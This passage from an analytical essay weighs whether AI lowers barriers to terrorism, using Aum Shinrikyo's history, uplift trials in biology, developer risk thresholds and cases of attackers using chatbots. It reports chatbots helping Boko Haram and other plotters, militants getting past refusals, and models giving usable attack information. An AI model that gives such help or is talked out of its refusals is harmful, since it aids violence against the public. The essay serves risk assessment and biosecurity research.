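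Much of that knowledge is tacit, and a good deal of it belongs to teams. A restaurant that hires a famous chef without the chef's old kitchen staff gets the recipes but not the habits of a dozen people who used to correct one another. In an earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that having the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon, because success also depends on how the experts work together. Someone has to keep the team in place, let its members talk freely and give them time to learn from mistakes.

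All of this is harder in a secret programme. Its leaders want each member to know as little as possible, in case of arrest or betrayal, but scientists work better when they can share what they learn. The leaders cannot advertise for staff or ask a stranger at another laboratory what went wrong. Strict religious groups are better at keeping secrets, as Berman and Laitin's club model predicts, but the loyalty within Aum also meant that subordinates would not give Asahara bad news.

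Danzig made a similar point about biology, which he said requires "a hands-on feel" gained only in the laboratory. He thought trained chemists could rely more on written instructions. Aum's record fits this, since its chemists produced a weapon that killed people and its biologists did not. But Aum is only one group, and its chemists may simply have been more skilled than its biologists.

One objection to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is that most of her evidence comes from states, which wanted dependable weapons for war. A terrorist might accept a much less reliable one. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a 2016 review of her book, welcomes it for correcting the belief that any government or terrorist group can easily make bioweapons and inevitably will. That belief was wrong, but bioweapons could be hard to make and still be within some terrorist groups' reach.

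### Guns, trucks and airliners

A group that wants to kill can usually do so without the trouble of making chemical or biological weapons. Mateen needed no laboratory to kill more than twice as many people in one night as Aum killed in Matsumoto and Tokyo together. The September 11 hijackers killed well over a hundred times as many as Aum did in those two attacks. They surprised American officials partly because, as Reader recounts, the Tokyo attack had convinced officials that future terrorism would be chemical and biological. The US government spent billions of dollars between 1998 and 2001 preparing for such attacks.

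The availability of easier weapons is therefore itself a barrier, because most attackers use them and never face the other barriers. Aum was unusual in this respect too. Guns are hard to obtain in Japan, which may have made other weapons more appealing, but Asahara's interest in exotic weapons went far beyond what that would explain. Reader describes much of it as fantasy.

### Was Aum a failure or a near miss?

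Aum had money, scientists, property, a cause it believed justified murder and police who mostly left it alone, yet after years of work it killed fewer people than one man has killed with a rifle and a pistol. The reassuring reading is that a poorer group under closer watch should do worse. In July 1995, the US State Department's counter-terrorism coordinator told a conference that a barrier had fallen and that similar attacks were likely. The terrorism scholar David Rapoport replied in 1999 that no threshold had been crossed and that the new spending was wasteful. The record since then supports the reassuring reading, as no terrorist group has carried out a comparable chemical attack on a city in the more than 30 years since the Tokyo attack.

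Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, drew the opposite lesson in Security Debrief (2011). A small number of committed scientists had made weapons that many experts thought only states could make. He thought only luck and Aum's strange internal politics had prevented many more deaths, and he wrote that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart." CNAS (2011) quotes Danzig and his co-authors making a comparison to Russian roulette, in which most extremist groups turn out to be harmless, like empty chambers, but some are loaded.

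Past failures offer only limited reassurance because there have been very few serious programmes, and Aum's, al-Qaeda's and the Islamic State's make up most of the list. If each serious programme had a one in three chance of killing hundreds of people, four in a row would still all fall short about 20 per cent of the time, so a record of four failures cannot rule out odds that high.

The two camps agree about what happened but disagree about whether Aum's faults were accidental. Bucci treats them as bad luck that another group might avoid. Yet the flattery, the paranoia and the leader's whims came from the same source as the willingness to kill. Asahara could order a massacre because his followers did not question him, and for the same reason they did not tell him when his weapons were useless. A group with Aum's aims could be run like a good laboratory, but having those aims makes this less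 likely. This is the best argument for the reassuring reading, but it concerns organisations rather than science, so it gives no reassurance about a group that needs fewer people.

### Which barriers could advice lower?

The table sorts the barriers by whether better advice, from an AI system or a human expert, could plausibly reduce them.

| Barrier | Example | Could advice lower it? |
|---|---|---|
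| Specialised knowledge | Aum's head of biology came from another specialism | Yes, where the missing part can be written down |
| Planning | Aum attacked Tokyo in a hurry | Partly, though it cannot remove the pressure |
| Keeping skilled people | Air strikes killed Islamic State specialists | Only by reducing the number needed |
| Tacit knowledge | Aum's biologists had theory and little of the right practice | Disputed |
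| Materials | Ivins had access through his job | Not obviously, since someone must still supply them |
| Secrecy and trust | The Rajneeshee leaders fell out | Only by making the group smaller |
| Fear and flattery | Asahara's aides exaggerated their progress | Not obviously |
| Police pressure | Aum repeatedly shelved its programmes | Not obviously |
| Will | The Rajneeshees did not aim to kill diners | No |
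| Easier weapons | Mateen used guns | Only if it helps with CBRN weapons more than with guns |

Access to materials held Aum back less than might be expected, because it could buy much of what it wanted on the open market. Japan has since banned the production and possession of the nerve agent Aum used in Tokyo. Access depends on laws and on alert suppliers, so governments can restrict it further no matter how easy the knowledge becomes to obtain.

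Whether AI weakens the tacit knowledge barrier is contested. In an interview summarized by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools bring new problems that take new expertise to solve. That was a reasonable reading of the history, in which better equipment had repeatedly failed to make up for inexperience. But she gave the interview in January 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Unlike a textbook, a model can look at a beginner's results and suggest what went wrong. Some of what people call tacit knowledge may also be knowledge that nobody wrote down, and trials that compare beginners with and without AI can test how much.

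The value of advice also depends on what else a group has. In 2016, air strikes held the Islamic State back more than a lack of expertise did, and in late 2001 al-Qaeda lacked a place to work. Before 1995, Aum had premises, money, materials, time and the will to kill, but lacked competence and candour. Good advice might have supplied some of the competence. A lone actor would learn more from the same advice than Aum's scientists would have, but would still have to find the materials, practise and escape notice.

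## How much does AI help beginners with dangerous biology?

Researchers can test whether AI makes up for the laboratory practice that Aum's biologists lacked. Since 2024 they have run several trials comparing people who use AI with people who do not. AI helps beginners a great deal with written biology problems. It helped a little or not at all in the largest laboratory trial so far, but that trial used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old.

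### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have AI and the internet with a control group that has only the internet. Researchers assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers chose for themselves, the keenest users of AI might also be the quickest learners, and nobody could separate the effect of AI from that of talent. Random assignment spreads talent about evenly when the groups are large, but with five people in each, one gifted volunteer can decide the result.

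In trials, volunteers do harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous work. The results can show whether beginners acquire those skills, but not whether they could obtain dangerous materials, hide a laboratory or carry out an attack.

The early trials tested only planning, not laboratory work. In a RAND study published in 2024, teams posing as attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found gains too small to distinguish from chance. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's.

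By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a co-author of the later laboratory trial. This doesn't show that a beginner with o3 is as good as a virologist, because an expert wrote the questions in technical language and included all the relevant facts. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's reply makes sense and then follow its advice by hand.

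### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation Active Site. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks modelled on the laboratory work of building a virus.

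The participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, so the filters cannot explain the result. The staff judging the work did not know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

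That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

The title of a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, is a fair description of the main result, but nine completions are too few to show that AI is useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines the record of specialists and practised forecasters, who had expected lower rates of 12 and 27 per cent. Because so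 few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled them.

The trial is much better at ruling out a dramatic effect. If AI had made completion five times as likely, about 25 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, but not with AI turning most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

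The AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers compared several tasks and counted the participants in two ways, and one significant result among that many comparisons is weak evidence.

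Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so a few strong performers can put their group ahead at every step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend without statistical significance.

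When the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helped at least somewhat at 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after the trial, partly because so few tasks were completed, so the result is a reasonable estimate but does not confirm that AI helped.

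The trial's interval is wide enough to include both uplifts that would change an attacker's decision and uplifts that would not. In the earlier invented example, an attacker whose mass-casualty plan had a 5 per cent chance of success preferred a conventional attack until that chance passed 12 per cent. If the uplift on a typical task carried over to the whole plan, which nobody has shown, an uplift of 1.42 would raise the chance to about 7 per cent, and the attacker would still prefer a conventional attack. An uplift of 2.62 would raise it to about 13 per cent, and the attacker would choose the mass-casualty plan.

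### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

The volunteers sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60 per cent uploaded photographs for the models to interpret. But heavy users did no better than light users on the one task with enough successes to check. The models sometimes gave wrong answers, which are hard for a beginner to spot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

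This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that laboratory skill is hard to pass on in writing, since a video shows what someone's hands are doing. It fits less well with another result. The researchers expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Some skills that look tacit may only need patience, repeated attempts and a good video. If so, the skill barrier was already lower than the history of weapons programmes suggests, and AI did less to lower it.

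Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. The internet group seems to have overestimated the benefit of AI. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure uplift by asking people how much AI would help or has helped.

The volunteers had some advantages over an attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, could work openly, did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, and were paid to attend. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, which gives some support to Amodei's point that most disturbed individuals lack the patience for months of work.

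In other ways the trial was stricter than real life. Participants could not study the tasks at home, ask anyone for advice or continue beyond eight weeks, all of which a committed group could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people are getting better at using AI and the models keep improving.

The few other hands-on studies are too small to settle much. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons lab, ran a pilot with about ten of its own employees who had no lab experience. Those with access to AI seemed to do slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

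### A fourfold gain at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on problems they could solve at a computer, using AI models from about the same period. The 57 participants worked through eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had done four of the sets without AI, and beginners with AI outscored them on three.

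The comparison with experts somewhat overstates how well the beginners did, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give beginners ample time. Accuracy can also remain low after a large relative improvement. If beginners without AI got 5 per cent of the answers right, a fourfold increase would bring them to only about 20 per cent.

The groups were not entirely random either. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Comparing each person with themselves is an advantage, but ten people is a small sample. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each. A few participants also found some of the published questions online. None of these problems seems large enough to account for a fourfold gain.

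More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, because the beginners asked the wrong questions or overruled correct answers. So the beginners had access to a model that was better than they were and used it imperfectly, without really becoming experts themselves. Their scores could rise with the next model even if they learned no biology.

Both trials used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better technology cannot explain most of the gap between the roughly fourfold gain on written tasks and the roughly 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory. The nature of the work is a likelier explanation, because a model can complete a written task by producing the answer, but a beginner in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure. AI in 2025 could therefore plausibly have supplied the specialist knowledge that Aum lacked, but its effect on practical skill,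 which Aum also lacked, remained uncertain.

### Newer models

Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and no comparable public trial appears to have tested beginners in a laboratory with a late-2026 model. Evidence about newer models comes mostly from written tests, exercises with experts and the developers' own judgements.

Written tests are becoming less able to measure progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model scored 58 per cent on a virology test on which experts had averaged 22 per cent, no better than the 59 per cent scored by Mythos 5. Since o3 had already beaten most experts on similar questions in early 2025, another high score is little evidence of what a beginner could now do.

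Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. This is close to premise 4 of the argument about attackers. A model crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. Such a team would be more like a state programme or a richer, better-run Aum.

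Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities as a conservative assumption, but says it is difficult to be fully confident that the model passes the threshold. The classification therefore doesn't show that beginners have succeeded with the model's help. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 because it produces few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that usually only skilled people catch.

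The judgement on CB-2 has become harder to make. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic called its decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August, says that Fable 5, the version for general use, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company thinks the model could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, also released in June, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

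OpenAI has reached similar conclusions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level for models that could meaningfully help novices to create known threats. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* gives the same rating to a model built for biology and places it below "Critical", the next level up. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that the strongest GPT-5.6 model meaningfully helped experts but still needed human input because of its limited judgement.

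The newest results concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company offers Mythos only to vetted organisations and gives everyone else Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two exercises in which teams used Mythos on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without Mythos they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

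These figures suggest that AI now saves skilled people a lot of time, but that the resulting plans are still poor. They do not strictly measure uplift, because they rely on estimates by graders and participants instead of a control group. Such estimates can be unreliable, as the internet group in Hong's trial showed.

Critics also doubt that the exercises could detect a dangerous model in time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that much of Anthropic's decision on CB-2 rested on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons. Two rated the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. With so few experts, choosing different ones could change the verdict. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what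 result would have changed its mind. That is a fair request, because outsiders can't easily check a threshold without a stated test.

### Beginners or trained people?

Most trials use beginners because making beginners capable would most increase the number of people able to attack. But beginners can improve by a larger ratio than trained biologists and still be less likely to succeed. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of completing some task from 5 to 20 per cent and a trained biologist's from 40 to 60. The beginner's chance has quadrupled and the biologist's has risen by half, but the biologist is still three times as likely to succeed.

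The same is true of whole populations. In an invented example, 1,000 willing beginners each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a biological attack, and ten willing people with relevant training each have a 1 in 20 chance. Tripling the beginners' chances adds 0.2 to the expected number of successful attacks, while raising the trained people's chances by only 50% adds 0.25. A trial that found little uplift among beginners would not measure the larger part of the danger.

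Some evidence suggests that training helps people get more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Its science fellows also found they needed their expertise to ask useful questions. *Section 2*, an online digest of the system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes a written virology trial in which biologists with doctorates scored higher with AI than those without it. It also reports that they made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with an older Claude model.

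Laboratory evidence is scarcer. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how GPT-5 helped Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, make a harmless laboratory procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments. This shows that a model can improve practical work done by competent people. The experiments had no control group, so they cannot show how much the model improved on what those people would have done alone.

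The result most relevant to religiously motivated attackers may come from an exercise about protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Anthropic and a partner organisation paired five biologists, two plant disease experts and three general microbiologists, with specialists in using AI. The experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. With AI, general microbiologists could produce plans nearly as good as those of plant disease experts.

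Aum's head of biology was in much the same position. Organised religious movements have had little trouble attracting educated people, so a beginner who knows nothing is a poor stand-in for them. Such a beginner is more like a lone actor, who cannot recruit a scientist and has nobody to notice the AI's mistakes.

Hong's volunteers fall somewhere between the two. They were new to laboratory work, but 81 per cent were undergraduates, half were in biological fields and another third were in other sciences, engineering or mathematics. Their low completion rate is therefore mildly reassuring about both untrained loners and militants with a general scientific education, at least when they use models from mid-2025.

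There is little public evidence about how much AI helps people with years of laboratory practice, and no public trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a laboratory. A fair comparison is difficult because two biologists with the same degree may have very different skills. In the discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one commenter suggests that randomly assigning about 100 experts would solve this. That is fewer people than Hong and colleagues recruited, though experts are harder to find and cost more.

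## How have attackers used AI so far?

The volunteers in uplift trials did not want to hurt anyone, so this section looks at how real attackers have used AI. The public record covers one insurgent movement in some depth and a few dozen plots, most only in outline. Almost all of it concerns conventional weapons.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The fullest account is *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a July 2026 report by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They came from the movement's two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and the group usually known as JAS. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, reports that the interviewees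 included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

The interviewees said that both factions had set up units to work with AI. Members of these units questioned chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions up the chain of command and waited for answers.

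Foreign operatives visited ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session had about 30 to 50 people. Chow (2026) writes in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the trainers were "likely" part of the Islamic State's network. Former members of JAS described similar training from different jihadist contacts. Between them, the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, so they did not depend on one company with weak safeguards.

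Boko Haram fighters asked chatbots for help with explosives, with unfamiliar or broken weapons, with planning attacks and keeping them secret, and with working out afterwards what had gone wrong. Former members credited AI with more powerful bombs, better coordination and fewer losses. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one of them telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Juelich describes the chatbots' role as "operational assistant". Many of the fighters' questions were mundane, and some would have been harmless coming from anyone else.

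Amodei worries about a loner with a chatbot, but Boko Haram took up AI as an organisation, with trainers, a budget and rules about who could use it. Juelich thinks the units make the skill more durable than it would be if it depended on any one member. The Islamic State, by contrast, relied on a few specialists for its chemical weapons, and air strikes killed some of them.

The chatbots sometimes refused to help. Trained users told Juelich that the refusals were "manageable rather than prohibitive", and she concluded that these users had got past some of the safeguards. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, overstates her findings by crediting her with showing how easily terrorists can bypass all of the safeguards. She did not test whether the same methods would work on the latest models.

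HSToday reports that some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has remained conventional. Juelich reports no CBRN work, with or without AI. ADF Magazine writes that neither faction has been able to acquire CBRN weapons, which suggests that they tried, but nothing reported from the interviews shows that they did. Openness to such weapons is also easy to express and hard to interpret. ISWAP taxes villagers around Lake Chad, and its leaders would have to live with the effects of any weapon that spread unpredictably.

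### How reliable are the interviews?

Reports disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the most recent in mid-2025. Juelich's own dates, which should be the most reliable, are summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates are probably when the events described in the interviews happened. In an AFP interview that appears in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said that the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, with one militant able to speak about 2025.

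Chatbots in 2023 and 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the interviews are weak evidence of what Boko Haram could do with a current model. A newer model would have more information to give, but it might also refuse more requests.

There are good reasons to take the accounts seriously. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped her win people's trust, and she interviewed each person twice on average. Members of two warring factions with different trainers told her similar stories. Graig Klein, the terrorism scholar who reanalysed Piazza's casualty figures, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

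Still, these accounts are recollections, sometimes of events two or three years earlier, without chat logs or captured records to check them against. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate what it could do, or prefer to talk about what a machine contributed rather than what they did themselves. Because the factions restricted access, some interviewees may also have been repeating what they heard from the AI units. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist who has reached similar conclusions in her own research, told the Washington Examiner that such evidence is "not perfect" alone and becomes much more valuable when combined with what intelligence agencies and AI companies know.

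It is harder to tell what would have happened without AI. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Boko Haram was skilled at bombing long before chatbots existed. In 2011 it drove a car bomb into the United Nations building in Abuja and killed more than 20 people.

One former member recalled that the group's explosions were smaller before it consulted AI. That comparison is better evidence than a general feeling that AI was useful. But the chatbots arrived at the same time as foreign jihadists, new equipment and considerable attention from the leadership, and the bomb-makers were also gaining experience. Any of these could have made the explosions bigger.

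In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the people who had AI grew less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, which is another reason for caution. Boko Haram's members had one advantage over those volunteers, because the size of an explosion is easier to judge than the quality of a beginner's laboratory work. AI probably helped Boko Haram's members with weapons they already had, but nobody can say by how much.

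### Counting plots

Outside Nigeria, the evidence comes mostly from police investigations. ICCT's analysis, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, excludes propaganda and covers plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI played some part in the preparations. They count at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025, and then say they will analyse twelve, which is the better figure for the size of their dataset.

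In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack motivated by an extremist ideology. They alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but have not made public what the AI contributed.

Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, keeps a larger list. Its tracker has more than 30 public cases in which AI played an operational role, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. This is consistent with ICCT's smaller total, which leaves out Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Sources also agree that attackers' use of AI is growing. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found a marked increase that year, with plotters using chatbots to learn faster and get interactive guidance.

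A rising count of plots involving AI does not by itself show that AI is making plots more numerous or more dangerous. Suppose that 40 per cent of young adults in some country use a chatbot every week, and that people who plan attacks do so at the same rate. Then about 40 of every 100 plots will involve a chatbot, even if it makes no difference to any of them. If usage doubles, so will the count. To show that AI made a difference, a researcher would need to compare plots with and without AI and find that those with AI got further or did more harm. The lists contain only plots that involved AI, the same weakness that Ashworth and colleagues found in Pape's list of suicide attacks.

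The lists also miss cases. Police may not examine a suspect's AI conversations, or may not publish them, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no records with a company. Somebody therefore used AI in at least thirty plots, but this count doesn't show how many plots needed it.

To test chatbots, Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models well over 2,000 requests based on real terrorist activity. DW reports that 32 per cent produced "genuinely usable" information. Open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. ICCT says a third of the models gave helpful answers, but the figure is a share of the answers, so every model could have failed some of the time. Biosecurity experts have also obtained alarmingly detailed answers in tests that the New York Times reported and *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses.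 A usable answer does not necessarily give an attacker uplift, and it does harm only if someone acts on it.

### Two cases from India

The deadliest religiously motivated attack with a reported AI link is the car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025, which killed more than a dozen people. Indian investigators identified the driver as a doctor, Umar un Nabi, and arrested several other medical professionals. According to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), Tech Against Terrorism found that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.

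If that finding holds up in court, it would establish that members of the cell asked a chatbot about explosives, but not that they depended on the answers. The cell had educated members, several accomplices and time, and police had seized a very large stock of explosive material from its associates shortly before the blast. Gathering that much material takes money, suppliers and secrecy, which advice does little to provide. The doctors resemble the educated militants in Bergen and Pandey's study more than they resemble Amodei's disturbed loner. They might have managed without AI, though they were also the sort of people who could make good use of it.

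In the same week, police in Gujarat announced the arrest of another doctor, whom they accused of preparing a plant poison for an attack and taking instructions from an Islamic State-linked handler abroad. This is one of the few recent religious plots involving a CBRN weapon, so it would be a much more significant case for premise 4 if a chatbot had helped him, but there is no good public evidence that one did. He had a medical degree and, according to police, a human adviser, and he never carried out an attack.

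### Attacks without a religious motive

The official evidence of AI use is better in several cases unrelated to religion. On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, blew up a rented vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. The Las Vegas police recovered his ChatGPT history and said he had used the chatbot to prepare. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

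Livelsberger was hardly a beginner, given his military training. He may not have meant to kill anyone else, since he described the explosion in his notes as a wake-up call for the country.

Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed the fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May, had also consulted an AI chat program about explosives, according to a federal criminal complaint against Daniel Park. Investigators accused Park of sending Bartkus large amounts of explosive material and spending about two weeks at his home. Park died in custody that June, so no jury ever tested the allegations. If they are true, Bartkus had both a supplier and a companion who shared his beliefs. The supplier would have mattered more, because a chatbot can provide information but not materials.

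Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All of them survived. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. A knife attack requires almost no technical skill, so he did not need AI to be able to carry it out, though a chatbot may have helped him organise his thoughts or stay committed to the attack.

AI's role is least clear in the case with the most deaths. In February 2026 an 18-year-old with guns killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, which led to an argument about whether companies should have to warn the police. A lawsuit on behalf of a wounded pupil alleges that ChatGPT helped with the planning. The ban shows only that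 the attacker was talking about violence months before the attack.

Grouping such cases as "AI-enabled terrorism" is questionable for more than one reason. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network at King's College London, reviewed three early cases and thought it unclear whether at least two of them were terrorism.

### Has AI made an attack possible?

To show that AI made an attack possible, investigators would need evidence that the attacker lacked some necessary skill, that AI supplied it, and that no video, manual or acquaintance would have done as well. None of the cases above meets that standard. Livelsberger had military training, the Delhi cell had several members, and Bartkus allegedly had a supplier. The attackers in Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge chose weapons that require little expertise.

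GNET also concluded that none of its three cases appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been difficult to get elsewhere. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps the longest public list of cases. Thred's *Terrorists are leveraging AI and its becoming harder to stay ahead* quotes him as saying that terrorists are using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities". Subrahmanian likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups relying on commercial and open-source products rather than building their own. Boko Haram's paid subscriptions fit that forecast.

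The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* makes the bolder claim that AI lets extremists research targets and methods at a level conventional search engines could not provide. The technology may well allow this. Juelich singles out chatbots' answers to follow-up questions and their step-by-step instructions as new for the fighters she studied. But so far there is no case in which better research clearly turned a failure into a success.

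AI could help more plots succeed by speeding up preparation, even if it gives plotters no new abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police have a 2 per cent chance of noticing a plot in any given week. They then have about a 33 per cent chance of noticing a plot that takes 20 weeks to prepare. If a chatbot halves the preparation time, that chance falls to about 18 per cent.

The same habit can expose a plotter, because the company that runs a commercial chatbot may notice a user discussing an attack. If that raises the weekly chance of detection from 2 to 4 per cent, the ten-week plot's overall chance of detection is back to about 33 per cent, and the time saved no longer reduces the plotter's risk. Whether the shorter plot outweighs the added exposure depends on whether companies are watching and what they do with what they see, since in the Tumbler Ridge case noticing was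 not enough to prevent the attack.

Nearly all the known uses of AI by attackers are conventional, yet AI companies' safety work concentrates heavily on CBRN weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) criticizes this focus. The criticism is fair with respect to present harm, since explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical attack by terrorists. The companies' priorities make more sense as protection against an attack much larger than any on record, and past bombings and stabbings are a poor guide to that risk.

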